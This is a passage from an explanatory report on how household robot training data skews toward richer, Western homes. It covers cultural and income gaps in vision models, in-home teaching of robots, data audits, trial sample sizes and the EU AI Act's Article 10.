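British experts gave an average of 42% across all the tasks, and Japanese experts 36%. The researchers asked only what would be technically possible, but many experts also considered what people would accept or pay for. Their answers are therefore partly guesses about demand, and aren't evidence that Japanese families want their dishes washed differently.

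Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that about 25% of Japanese households had a dishwasher in 2014, compared with 41% of British households in 2011, although both countries are rich. They suggest that smaller homes and the lower cost of women's labour may explain the difference. So an apparent cultural preference may result from having a small kitchen.

People who share a home may not agree either. In Japan, only 52% of men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any domestic work, compared with 88% in Britain. If the person who buys and sets up a robot rarely washes the dishes, the robot may learn that person's preferences instead of those of whoever usually does. Men were also much more willing than women to have a robot care for them at home when old or infirm, according to a study of 28 European countries described in the University of Oxford's *Men more willing than women to accept robot care in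 old age*.

Price doesn't explain all of the reluctance. For *Preferences for Domestic AI and Robots in Japan*, Omori, Nagase and Usui (2026) showed 4,951 married people descriptions of home-cooking robots and estimated from their answers that a subsidy covering two-thirds of the price would hardly increase adoption. The researchers stress safety, reliability and privacy, which matter more for a robot that cooks at home than for a machine in a factory.

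### Do the models know about other customs?

The vision-language models that VLAs start from might know about household customs that are missing from the robot recordings. Tests of this knowledge show large differences between countries. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) summarises several of these tests. In CulturalVQA, which has 2,378 questions about pictures from 11 countries, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 43% to 72% by country. Models did better on clothing and rituals than on food and drink, which matter more in a kitchen. In another test, CVQA, models did worse when asked in a local language than in English, even about local culture.

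Models newer than GPT-4V do better on at least some cultural questions. Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models on 5,095 questions about what people in culturally varied pictures think, feel or intend, and the best scored 93.88%. The leading models had six to eight billion parameters, not many more than π0.7, so a model small enough for a robot can hold a good deal of cultural knowledge. But the researchers warn that the models may have scored higher by choosing whichever answer sounded most positive. Accuracy was much lower, between 19% and 83%, on questions about people who believe something false.

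Cultural knowledge would help a robot only if it affected what the robot does. A robot's model might correctly answer that many Finnish families dry plates in a cupboard above the sink, but the robot might still put them on the counter because most of its training demonstrations end that way. The robot would also need information about whether the family it works for follows the custom.

### Should a robot start with regional habits?

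Without a regional default, a robot that has not yet learned anything about its household will follow the habits of whichever homes supplied most of its recordings. People who favour regional defaults can therefore argue that the robot will start with some default anyway, so someone should choose it deliberately. If most owners never change a setting, that default will stay in place for years.

This argument is older than today's robot models. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) called for robots that adapt to a person's cultural background, such as in how they greet someone. It cites an experiment in which Dutch participants met one robot customised for German culture and another for Japanese culture. The results gave preliminary support to the idea that people more readily accept a robot customised for a culture closer to their own. But greetings are very different from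 chores. The claim that most people leave settings alone is also an assumption, because too few people own a general-purpose household robot for researchers to know how often owners would correct it.

Defaults may matter even more for robots that people hire, because someone paying by the hour has little reason to spend the first 20 minutes explaining where the plates go. In August 2026, the startup Tau Robotics began renting out cleaning robots in San Francisco, and Live Science's *Have your say* gives a price of $30 an hour for such cleaners.

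The main objection is that a regional default treats people as typical of the place where they live. *Culture-to-Culture Image Translation and User Evaluation* (2022) describes an imaginary 83-year-old Japanese woman, Yukiko, who sleeps on a futon on the floor. One night she falls in the dark and lies there until morning. Her son then sets up a robot and cameras to detect emergencies, but the robot's cultural database lists sleeping on the floor as common in a traditional Japanese house. A robot that relied only on this entry might mistake a fall for sleep, while a robot without it might raise an alarm every time Yukiko went to bed. The robot needs the location of her futon, which general information about Japan can't provide.

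Regional defaults would also be hard to get right with current data. A company that based its default for India on paid video might be copying a scripted routine or a staged house. Some rules also vary between households in the same region, so a default for Chicago would be wrong for either a family that keeps kosher or its neighbours who don't.

Asking each household avoids these problems, but it takes effort. Wu and colleagues used two examples for every storage place, so a home with 20 shelves and drawers would need about 40 examples. A robot can reduce that number by looking in the cupboards first to learn where things like cups are kept, but it can't learn by looking which sponge is for meat.

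The two approaches conflict less if the robot treats a default as a first guess. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that a family wants its dishes on the rack, and that families follow their own habit nine times in ten. After seeing the family put dishes on the shelf once, it should be 50% sure that they prefer the shelf, and after seeing it twice, 90% sure. If it had started with a better regional default, 70% in favour of the shelf, one observation would have made it about 95% sure. With the poorer default, the robot would therefore need one more observation to be at least 90% sure.

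That works only if the robot remembers what it sees in each home, and training on other people's demonstrations doesn't provide that memory. It also works only if a wrong first guess does little harm. Moving a plate from a rack to a shelf takes a few seconds, so a robot can reasonably guess and wait to be corrected. Using the meat sponge on a dairy dish in a kosher kitchen is much harder to put right, so the robot should ask first.

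## What narrows the gaps, and at what cost?

Image models work much better in unfamiliar homes after training on pictures from similar places. Adding more general web pictures helps much less for poorer households. Robots can also learn from a few demonstrations in the home where they will work, but someone has to give them, and the homes that need them most are those missing from the training data. No published test of these remedies seems to compare robots in richer and poorer homes.

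### Paying people to photograph their own things

Fine-tuning on Dollar Street photographs almost removed the income gap, but only in a test on other photographs from the same project. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) checked whether specially collected pictures would also improve a model's performance on pictures from other sources.

Researchers hired more than 4,500 people in six regions through Appen, a company that pays people to supply data. These people took 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, including stoves, hand soap, fences and buses. The photographs are spread roughly evenly across objects and regions. Each cost $1.08, including quality checks but not the researchers' time, so the total was about $67,000.

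The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their pictures. One learned from 38,353 ImageNet photographs. For the other, they kept 8,533 of those and replaced the rest with 29,820 from GeoDE, so any improvement came from different pictures and not from a larger number. This is how accurate the two models were on GeoDE photographs they hadn't trained on:

| Region | ImageNet only | Mostly GeoDE |
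|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% |
| The Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| South-East Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |
| Average | 66.9% | 87.8% |

This improvement, which the paper reports as 20.9%, is 20.9 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst regions halved, from 7.2 points to 3.6. Some of the gain probably came from the model adapting to the style of GeoDE's pictures, since the test photographs were taken under the same instructions.

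Dollar Street is a fairer test. On the 13 kinds of object that both collections contain, accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, but it fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves. Photographers had sent in too few photos of stoves until the researchers defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction". That definition leaves out charcoal and wood, which may help explain why accuracy on stoves fell.

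Other instructions also made the pictures less like the hardest ones in Dollar Street. Photographers had to choose a well-lit place and keep the object unobstructed, while Gustafson and colleagues linked darkness and partly hidden objects to mistakes on pictures from poorer homes. South Asia isn't one of the six regions. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't break down the nine-point gain by income, so it isn't clear how much poorer households benefited.

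A second experiment tested how well pictures from one collection train a model to recognise objects in the other. A model needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to recognise Dollar Street objects as well as a model trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures. When the test used GeoDE pictures, training on all 4,788 Dollar Street pictures of the shared objects worked less well than training on 250 from GeoDE. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that a GeoDE picture is more useful. Both results also fit a simpler explanation, that pictures help most when they closely resemble the ones in the test. If that holds for robots, a small set of recordings from homes like those where the robot will work could be as useful as a much larger set from elsewhere.

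GeoDE's $67,000 budget is modest by the standards of robot companies. At the $5 to $20 an hour that people typically earn for filming chores, it would pay for roughly 3,300 to 13,400 hours of video, before processing costs.

### Keeping more of the web

Developers often discard web pictures whose accompanying text isn't in English. *No Filter*, a Google DeepMind paper, measured the effect by training several versions of the SigLIP encoder on 10 billion examples each. Some versions were trained only on pictures with English text, and others on pictures from the whole web, with the text translated into English.

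| Test | English only | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, accuracy | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Dollar Street, gap between richest and poorest groups | 32.5 points | 27.4 points |
| GeoDE, accuracy | 91.8% | 92.8% |
| Landmarks around the world, accuracy | 43.8% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| COCO, finding the caption for a picture | 59.3% | 54.0% |

Worldwide data narrowed the income gap by about five points, to 27 points. The largest gain was on landmarks, which matter little to a household robot. Dropping the filter also lowered scores on ImageNet and COCO, two standard benchmarks with mostly Western pictures, so a developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that the filter was a good idea.

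Training in two stages avoids most of this trade-off. A model trained first on worldwide data and then on English data for the last sixth of its training matched the English-only model on ImageNet and beat it by two points on landmarks. The opposite order worked less well. A model that switched from English to worldwide data for the last sixth reached 46.2% on landmarks, compared with 49.5% for models that used worldwide data throughout. But a model that switched for the last third reached 49.2%, so a long enough second stage can correct a narrow start, at least for landmarks. Training a new model from scratch takes more than 12 times as much computation as the short second stage that the researchers often found sufficient.

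*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a much larger collection would help. The researchers gathered 100 billion pictures with text, ten times as many as the largest collections reported before, and applied no language or quality filter. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so models trained on smaller collections were shown each picture many times.

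On standard benchmarks, going from 10 billion different pictures to 100 billion made no significant difference. Tests of cultural diversity did improve significantly. After a few examples from each place, a medium-sized model could tell where a Dollar Street photograph came from 41.7% of the time, up from 35.9%. Recognising what was in the photograph is more useful to a robot, and there the largest model improved only from 51.4% to 52.6%. The income gap hardly moved:

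| Model size | 1 billion pictures | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32.5 points | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | 29.7 points | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| Large | 32.2 points | 33.0 | 32.1 |

Wang and colleagues say that the larger collection reduces disparities. Their figures support this for regions in GeoDE, where the gap shrank for all three sizes, but barely support it for incomes in Dollar Street. Photographs of poor homes may be rare on the web, in which case collecting more of everything would not increase their share.

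Two other changes had clearer effects. Filtering out pictures that didn't closely match their text made models worse on the culturally diverse tests. Raising the share of seven languages, including Hindi, Bengali and Swahili, from under 1% of the data to 7% improved results in those languages and on the cultural tests, with only a slight loss elsewhere.

None of this is certain to carry over to robots. The researchers also built versions of PaliGemma, the model π0 started from, on their encoders, and the larger collection brought no consistent improvement on a range of other tasks. But none of those tasks compared households, so a benefit for poorer homes could have gone unnoticed.

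### Half an hour of teaching per task

A company can let the robot learn in the home where it will work instead of trying to anticipate every home. Shafiullah, Rai and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On Bringing Robots Home* with Dobb-E, a system for teaching a robot simple household tasks.

Researchers attached an iPhone to a $25 grabber, the kind people use to reach high shelves. The robot has a matching gripper with an iPhone in the same position, so its camera view nearly matches the one in the demonstrations. Volunteers took the tool into 22 New York homes and recorded 5,620 demonstrations, or 13 hours, of tasks such as opening drawers and flipping switches. The researchers then trained a vision encoder on this video.

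To teach the robot a task in a new home, someone demonstrates it about 24 times from slightly different positions, which takes around five minutes. Processing the recordings takes another five, and training takes about 20 minutes on a good graphics card. The robot can then try the task by itself.

Shafiullah and colleagues did this for 109 tasks in ten other homes in and around New York. The robot tried each task ten times and succeeded in 81% of attempts. It succeeded at least half the time on 102 tasks. It was best at closing air fryers and flipping cushions, and worst at picking things up and placing them precisely, where it succeeded 56% of the time.

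In the researchers' tests, the encoder trained on 13 hours of video from New York homes raised success by at least 23% compared with encoders trained on far larger internet collections. This suggests that a small amount of home video can be more useful than a much larger amount of web data. But unlike the web data, the home video also showed the same gripper the robot uses, from the same angle as the robot's camera, which may account for much of the advantage.

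Most of the tasks were very short, and demonstrations averaged about four seconds. When the researchers combined several steps in their laboratory, the robot put a cup in a drawer in six of ten attempts and a muffin in a toaster oven in one of ten. More demonstrations of the same kind might not fix some of the robot's failures in homes. A shiny air-fryer handle reflected the person during the demonstrations and the robot during the test, and the robot failed all ten times. It also couldn't reach above about a metre, and it began to tip over when it pulled a heavy door by a high handle.

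The ten homes don't represent a wide range of households. Friends and colleagues lent them, and four had an air fryer. Still, the method should suit unusual homes better than most remedies do, because the demonstrations show the family's own stove or basin and can also show how the family uses it. If someone always picks up the blue sponge for the dairy dishes, the robot might learn that too, which could prevent a preference mismatch as well as a failure. Dobb-E's tests didn't cover such rules.

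### Fewer demonstrations, and sometimes none

Researchers have since applied the same idea to vision-language-action models. Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* that these models still need fine-tuning to suit a particular robot, setting and task. Their method uses a few demonstrations to find the parts of the model that matter for the task, and adjusts only those.

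*ExpReS-VLA* (Syed, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) adapted an existing model with 12 demonstrations and 31 seconds of computing on a single high-end graphics card. On five tasks with a real robot, the adapted model succeeded 98% of the time, even with backgrounds and objects that weren't in the demonstrations. With ordinary fine-tuning, the success rate was 84.7% in familiar conditions and 32% in unfamiliar ones. A household would mainly notice the time spent recording the demonstrations, which the 31 seconds don't include.

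Other methods leave the model unchanged and give it examples to consult as it works. *When Does Retrieval Help?* (2026) describes one called RICL, which looks up relevant moments from about 10 to 20 demonstrations of a new task. In *One-shot Human Video-Guided Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the robot gets a single video of a person doing the task, with no record of robot movements. A video like this would be much easier for a family to provide. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead have the robot improve from its own attempts. The robot needs a signal of whether each attempt went well, and a family may not want it to practise with breakable things such as plates.

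A newer approach may need no demonstrations. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that within weeks of OpenAI releasing GPT-6 Astra, robots directed by general-purpose models matched or beat specially trained robot models on many benchmarks. Such a system can store facts about a household, like where a cup belongs, so a family could correct it by talking to it. The benchmarks don't compare types of home, however. The paper also lists limited reaction time and irreversible mistakes among the remaining problems.

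### Who has the time and the skill?

The people who used the grabber to teach the robot in Dobb-E's tests were mostly experienced. To see how much that mattered, Shafiullah and colleagues asked two beginners to teach the robot the same two tasks in the laboratory, in opposite orders. The robot succeeded 10% of the time on the first beginner's first task, and never on the second beginner's. On their second tasks, it succeeded 70% and 90% of the time, close to the 70% and 100% that the researchers had achieved on those tasks. Two people are too few to generalise from, but practice seems to help quickly. Customers may still give up if the robot fails every time after their first attempt to teach it.

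Teaching a robot also takes time. At Dobb-E's pace, teaching 20 short tasks would take ten hours, including almost two hours of demonstrating. If a family wanted to teach the robot to wash up with two basins, demonstrating a ten-minute session 24 times would alone take four hours. Newer methods might need only one video instead of 24 demonstrations. To learn preferences alone, Wu and colleagues' robot needed only two examples for each storage place.

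Some people can't give demonstrations. Elderly and disabled people may benefit most from a household robot, as Li and colleagues suggest, but may also find it hardest to show one how to scrub a floor. A relative could do it for them, or the company could send a technician. A technician's visit adds little to the cost of a $20,000 robot in San Francisco, but in a poorer country with few customers, the company might have nobody to send.

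Teaching in the home also shifts the work of correcting for skewed training data from the company to some of its customers. A family whose kitchen resembles the training homes may be able to unpack the robot and use it, while a family whose kitchen doesn't has to spend hours making up for recordings the company didn't collect.

### Can worldwide video replace lessons at home?

Companies would rather sell a robot that works without lessons, and the robot maker Figure has published the most direct test of whether paid home video can achieve this. In September 2026 it sent humanoid robots running its new Helix 2.5 model into 30 homes where it had collected no data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots completed 56% of their chores, compared with 9% for a version without the company's video of human behaviour. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*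 (爱范儿, 2026) gives the count as 237 successes in 420 attempts.

According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, to pass a chore the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room, fold a towel and place it in a basket, or make a bed properly. Partly finished chores counted as failures, as did attempts in which a person stepped in for safety. Both versions had the same design and were trained on the same recordings of the three chores, made elsewhere, so the human video explains the difference between them.

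That video comes from people around the world who contribute through Figure's Index app. In *Introducing Index*, Figure said that it had paid them $15 million and that every 1,000 hours of video showed 116 different environments, or about one for every nine hours. According to *Figure's Billion-Dollar Bet*, the company plans to spend $1 billion on data and computing over a year.

The result is strong evidence that video from other people's homes can help a robot in an unfamiliar one, but weaker evidence about varied homes. All 30 test homes were rented houses and flats in the San Francisco Bay Area, one of the richest parts of the United States, and none of the chores involved water or cooking. The 9% version had no earlier training, so the comparison doesn't show whether video from many countries works better than the same amount from California. EgoVerse's robots needed matched recordings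 of people and robots before varied video helped, and Helix 2.5 also had recordings of its three chores to build on.

### Should the data follow the first buyers?

Robot companies have to decide which homes' data to pay for first. The founder of the data company Objectways thinks the right mix depends on where robots will be sold first, while *No Filter* calls on developers to stop starting with English-only data. *No Filter* is about image models, but its reasoning applies to robots too.

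A company has good reasons beyond immediate profit to record mainly in homes like its customers'. If its robot breaks plates in the first thousand homes, it may never sell widely, and revenue from early customers can pay for wider collection later. Recordings also seem to be most useful when they closely match the place of use, as in GeoDE's comparison of 250 pictures with 3,000. Figure's *Project Go-Big* took this approach before Index, using video of people in homes belonging to the property company Brookfield. Waiting may also save money. If a robot in 2030 can learn a new kind of kitchen from one video, a company that spent heavily on recording such kitchens in 2026 will have wasted its money, and the recordings may not suit the new robot's hands.

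People who want wide coverage from the start can reply that early choices tend to reinforce themselves. Once robots are in use, they can send back recordings from their owners' homes, so the data grows fastest where it is already plentiful. Engineers also choose test chores, grippers and arm lengths to suit those homes. Wide coverage needn't hurt early customers, since Figure's worldwide video helped robots in the Bay Area. A first step is also cheap. GeoDE's whole budget was less than 0.01 percent of the billion dollars Figure planned to spend in a year.

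The financial side of the disagreement comes down to how much more it costs to add a kind of home later. Suppose a company has a probability $p$ of selling to such homes in $t$ years, adding them later costs $k$ times as much as adding them now, and money spent later is discounted at a rate $r$ a year. Recording them now is cheaper on average if

$$p\,k > (1+r)^t$$

If the company has an even chance of selling there in five years and the discount rate is 10%, $k$ has to be more than about 3.2. If a few demonstrations will be enough later, $k$ could be below 1 and the company should wait. If it has to retrain the whole model, $k$ could be far higher. This calculation includes only the company's money, not what families lose while robots don't work in their homes.

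Nobody seems to have measured $k$ for a robot. One way to measure it would be to train three versions of the same model on equal hours of recordings. The first would use only American homes with fitted kitchens. The second would use an even mix of those and homes where people cook on charcoal and wash up in basins. The third would start with the American homes and add the others at the end. Researchers would then test all three in both kinds of home.

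If the mixed version did as well as the first in American kitchens, early buyers would lose nothing from wide coverage, and the case for following sales would be much weaker. If it did clearly worse there, and the third version caught up in the other homes after a few hours of new recordings, companies could reasonably wait to widen coverage. In the image studies, retraining only the last layer on Dollar Street photographs removed most of the regional gap, which favours waiting, but models that started with English-only data needed a long second stage to catch up on landmarks, which favours wide coverage from the start.

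The answer may also differ between the robot's software and its hardware. A company can send every customer a retrained model overnight, but if it designed the arms for worktops, the robots it has already sold still won't reach a basin on the floor.

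## How could the skew and its effects be measured?

An audit can measure the skew by comparing the homes in the training data with the homes people live in. Measuring the effects requires a trial that runs the same robot in different kinds of home. The audit takes little effort, because people who film their chores can answer ten questions about their homes in a few minutes. To detect a moderate performance gap, the trial would need about 160 homes, more than five times as many as Figure used to test Helix 2.5.

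### What to record about each home

An auditor would need roughly these fields:

| Field | Example | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Country, and city or countryside | India, countryside | Fit with national surveys |
| Dwelling | House, flat, single room, shared compound | Space for a robot to move |
| Use of the building | Lived in, rented for filming, mock home | Whether "India" means an Indian home |
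| Income band | One of five, adjusted for local prices | Coverage of poorer homes |
| People and rooms | Five people, two rooms | Crowding |
| Water | Kitchen tap, yard tap, carried | How washing-up starts |
| Power and cooking fuel | Frequent cuts; charcoal | Appliances and stoves |
| Who recorded | Resident, cleaner, researcher | Whose habits the video shows |
| Who chose the chore and method | Resident, company | Whether they are habits at all |
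| Codes for the home, scene and person | Random numbers | How many of each there are |

Some existing datasets could still be audited this way. DROID's raw data identifies buildings and collectors, so the project could probably fill in most of the table within weeks by writing to its 50 or so collectors about the 52 buildings.

Household surveys already include many of these questions. The Demographic and Health Surveys, which have covered about 90 low- and middle-income countries, collect data on water, electricity, cooking fuel, flooring and the number of rooms used for sleeping. An auditor who used the same wording could compare the answers directly by dividing a group's share of homes in the dataset by its share of surveyed households, much as Seaborn and colleagues did for nationality.

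Suppose 6 of a dataset's 200 homes (3%) have no indoor tap, while a survey finds that 30% of households have none. The ratio of the dataset's share to the survey's is 0.1. A developer could correct the proportion by showing the model those six homes ten times as often, but what it learns about homes without an indoor tap would still come from only six of them.

Income is the hardest field to compare. Many people don't know their household's income or won't reveal it, and money goes further in some countries than in others. The Demographic and Health Surveys rank households by possessions and housing instead of income. Dataset builders could do the same, though a ranking within one country doesn't show whether a better-off household there is richer than a poor one elsewhere.

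### Why hours, scenes and homes need separate counts

An invented dataset shows how much the choice of unit matters. Ten homes in Chicago supply 80 hours of video each, and 100 homes in Lagos supply two hours each:

| Unit | Chicago | Lagos | Chicago's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Scenes | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| Homes | 10 | 100 | 9% |

A company could truthfully describe this dataset as mostly Nigerian, counting homes, or mostly American, counting hours. The share of homes is the right figure to compare with surveys, because surveys count households. But a model trained equally on every hour would learn mainly from the Chicago data.

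An auditor can combine the two by calculating how many equally filmed homes would be as concentrated as the real set. If $s_i$ is the share of hours from home $i$, that number is

$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The figure is about 15 for the invented dataset, although that dataset has 110 homes. Developers also choose how often a model trains on each dataset, so the shares should come from the final training mixture.

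The codes in a dataset may not correspond to homes. RekaDaily-10k has one code per person, so two people who share a flat would have two codes, and someone who films at home and at work would have one. However, Reka sorts the videos into projects, including one for household tasks and one for commercial settings, which helps to separate homes from workplaces.

### What did people find when they merged robot datasets?

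Researchers who combine datasets are well placed to notice missing documentation. *All Robots in One* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes ARIO, a collection of about three million recordings that a team in China built, including 2.3 million from existing datasets. The team found that datasets stored robot movements in incompatible ways and that several lacked timestamps, which developers need to match each camera image to the robot's movement at that moment.

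The ARIO paper compares its dataset with five others on sensors, tasks, size, robots, format and timestamps, but not on where the recordings were made. The ARIO standard requires each series of recordings to have a file describing the scene, the robot and the sensors. That file could easily include the country and water supply too, if the standard required them.

Dataset totals can be hard to reconcile. Wang and colleagues list 92,000 recordings for DROID, while Khazatsky and colleagues count 76,000 successful trajectories. For Open X-Embodiment, their respective figures are 2.4 million and 1.4 million. Failed attempts and later additions may explain the differences, but an auditor would still have to find out which version a developer trained on.

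### Can a dataset protect privacy and still be audited?

Reka removed GPS coordinates, device identifiers and recording times from RekaDaily-10k. The case for removing coordinates is strong, because a stranger could use them to find someone's home. But no published field gives a location instead, and without the recording times, nobody can tell when a family does its chores.

A company could convert the coordinates into a country and "city" or "countryside" before deleting them, and the times into "morning" or "evening". Each coarse category reveals little on its own, but a combination of them can identify a home. With 50 countries, four types of dwelling, five income bands, three water sources and four fuels, there are 12,000 combinations. In a dataset of 2,000 homes, many combinations would describe a single home, and a neighbour who recognised the kitchen could look up the family's income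 band.

The usual protection is to merge categories until at least, say, ten homes share each combination, but that hides the rarest homes first, which are the ones an audit most needs to find. Another option is to publish a separate total for each field, such as the number of homes without a tap, with no link to individual videos. Outsiders could then check for skew at little risk to anyone, but a developer couldn't use the totals to rebalance the training data or compare results between groups. For that, the company could give developers and auditors the linked fields under a confidentiality agreement.

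Leaving income out altogether mainly makes it harder to detect when a robot works worse for poorer families. It doesn't prevent the problem because, as Londoño and colleagues point out, models can pick up characteristics like income from the rest of the data even when nobody has labelled them.

### Could a model guess income from the pictures?

Where a dataset has no household fields, an auditor might use a vision model to estimate them. But the encoders discussed in earlier sections located fewer than half of the photographs correctly, even after a few examples from each place. A system built for this task should do better, particularly with video that includes food packets, plug sockets and speech.

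Even fairly accurate guesses can mislead when poor homes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 homes are poor, and a model correctly labels 80% of the poor homes and 90% of the others:

| | Actually poor | Not poor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled poor | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Labelled not poor | 10 | 855 | 865 |

An audit based on these labels would report that 13.5% of the homes are poor, when the real figure is 5%, and 70% of the homes labelled poor would be mislabelled. The auditor could correct the total after checking the model on a sample of homes with known incomes, as long as the sample resembled the rest of the dataset.

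The mistakes would also distort the measured gap between a robot's performance in poor homes and in others. If a robot succeeded 50% of the time in poor homes and 80% in the others, the labels would make these figures look like 71% and 80%, so the 30-point gap would appear to be less than nine points. This assumes the labelling mistakes are random. If the model labels a home "poor" because it looks dark and cluttered, and robots also struggle in dark and cluttered homes, the labels could exaggerate the gap instead.

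People or models could list what is visible in each clip, such as a tap, a gas ring or a basin on the floor. This would be safer than guessing a family's finances, and these details affect the robot directly. The lists would be incomplete, because a clip of someone ironing doesn't show how they cook.

### How should a robot trial compare homes?

A fair trial would test the same robot and software on the same chores in every home. The researchers would choose homes by type instead of taking whichever were available. To separate the effects of income and region, they could test richer and poorer homes in each of two countries. They would define each chore by its result, such as clean and rinsed dishes, so that a home with two basins wouldn't score lower for having no sink.

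Tests also need to count homes where the robot can't work at all. If a team drops a home because the doorway is too narrow or the power keeps failing, the published success rate will cover only homes that suit the robot. Noting why each attempt failed also helps, since more varied training recordings can fix only some kinds of failure.

The results should be reported separately for each group, because an average can hide a large gap. If a robot succeeds 80% of the time in nine tenths of the test homes and 50% in the rest, its average is

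$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 77\%$$

That average is only three points below the robot's success rate in the homes it suits. An update could raise the average while making the robot worse in the smaller group of homes. If success rose to 84% in most homes and fell to 45% in the others, the average would rise to about 80%.

### How many homes would a trial need?

The number depends on the size of the gap. Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between 80% success in one group and 70% in another. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists. If every attempt is independent, each group needs about

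$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3\,\big]}{(0.8 - 0.7)^2} \approx 290 \text{ attempts}$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. The term in brackets measures how much results vary by chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

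Attempts in the same home aren't independent, however. A slippery floor or an awkward drawer can spoil all of them. Statisticians describe this with a within-home correlation, $\rho$, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every attempt in a home has the same result. With $m$ attempts per home, the number of attempts has to be multiplied by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With ten attempts per home and a correlation of 0.2, this is 2.8. Each group then needs about 810 attempts, or 82 homes. More attempts in each home help less and less:

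| Attempts per home | Attempts per group | Homes per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 290 | 290 |
| 5 | 520 | 105 |
| 10 | 810 | 82 |
| 20 | 1,390 | 70 |
| 50 | 3,130 | 63 |

Each group needs at least 58 homes, no matter how many attempts the robot makes. Two groups of 82 homes, or 164 in total, would take almost eight months of working days at one home a day.

A bigger gap is much easier to find. Detecting a difference between success rates of 80% and 50% takes about 36 independent attempts per group, or roughly ten homes with ten attempts each. The formula is less reliable with so few homes, so a cautious team would add several more. A company could find out fairly cheaply whether its robot fails badly in homes without a fitted kitchen.

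The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. It could be lower for folding towels, which people can do on any table, than for washing dishes, which depends on the kitchen. Teams could help each other plan by publishing their results for each home, which would let anyone estimate the correlation.

### Could existing trials be divided by type of home?

Some trials have tested robots in several homes or laboratories, but most are too small or too uniform to compare types of home. Figure's robots made 420 attempts in 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. With a correlation of 0.2 between attempts in the same home, that is equivalent to about 117 independent attempts, so the 56% success rate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If half the homes had been houses and half flats, the trial could have reliably detected a difference in success rates only if it was about 26 points or more.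 The trial couldn't compare countries because every home was in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Dobb-E's 1,090 attempts took place in only ten homes, so on the same assumption they provide about as much information as 48 independent attempts. The tasks also differed from home to home, so a low score could reflect a hard task rather than an unsuitable home. EgoVerse's trials had a similar problem because its laboratories used different robots.

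RoboArena, a testing network launched in 2025, comes closer to what is needed. Researchers at seven universities use the same robot set-up as DROID, choose their own tasks and surroundings, and compare two models at a time without knowing which is which. Because the robot is the same everywhere, organisers could add the household fields and send the equipment to homes chosen by income or water supply. They would also need to compare success rates between groups of homes, because a model could rank first in every group and still work much worse in some than in others.

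### Measuring what the household wanted

Preference mismatch needs its own measurements, and the simplest is to ask people to rate each finished chore. Researchers should ask everyone in the home, especially whoever normally does that chore. Ratings are hard to compare between countries, though, because people in some places avoid the ends of a scale, and people in others may give a robot high ratings out of politeness to the visitor who brought it.

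Researchers could count how often people tell the robot to do a chore differently, and check whether that number falls as the robot learns. The number can also fall because the family has given up, so researchers should check whether people have stopped asking the robot to do that chore.

The most revealing measure may be the share of the robot's work that the family undoes. If a robot puts away 40 objects and the family moves 12 of them by the next day, that share is 30%. Some of those objects would have moved anyway because people use their belongings, so researchers would need to subtract the rate at which the family moves things that one of its own members put away. Rather than leave cameras running, they could ask the family to keep a list of what it moves.

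All three measures should cover finished chores only:

$$\text{mismatch rate} = \frac{\text{finished chores the household didn't want done that way}}{\text{finished chores}}$$

Suppose a robot finishes 90 of 100 chores in one group of homes, 9 of them in an unwanted way, and 50 of 100 in another group, 10 of them in an unwanted way. The counts are almost the same, but the mismatch rate, the share of finished chores done in an unwanted way, is 10% in the first group and 20% in the second. The second group has both more failures and a higher mismatch rate, and the failures partly hide the mismatch because they leave fewer finished chores in which it could appear.

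### Does European law require data from varied homes?

The European Union's AI Act has a rule about this kind of skew, but it may not apply directly to most household robots. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, paragraph 4 requires datasets to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which a system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. That setting could include kitchens without taps, and perhaps the way people wash up.

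The rule applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. For products, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an outside body to check the product. The Commission also counts some products that makers may check themselves only if they follow official standards.

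A safety component includes any part whose failure would endanger people or property. The Commission expects most smart appliances, such as washing machines and fridges, to fall outside this definition, because their failures are usually just inconvenient. A robot that carries boiling water past a child would probably fall within it. The second condition is harder to meet, and depends on which product law covers the robot:

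| Type of robot | Does Article 10(4) apply? |
|---|---|
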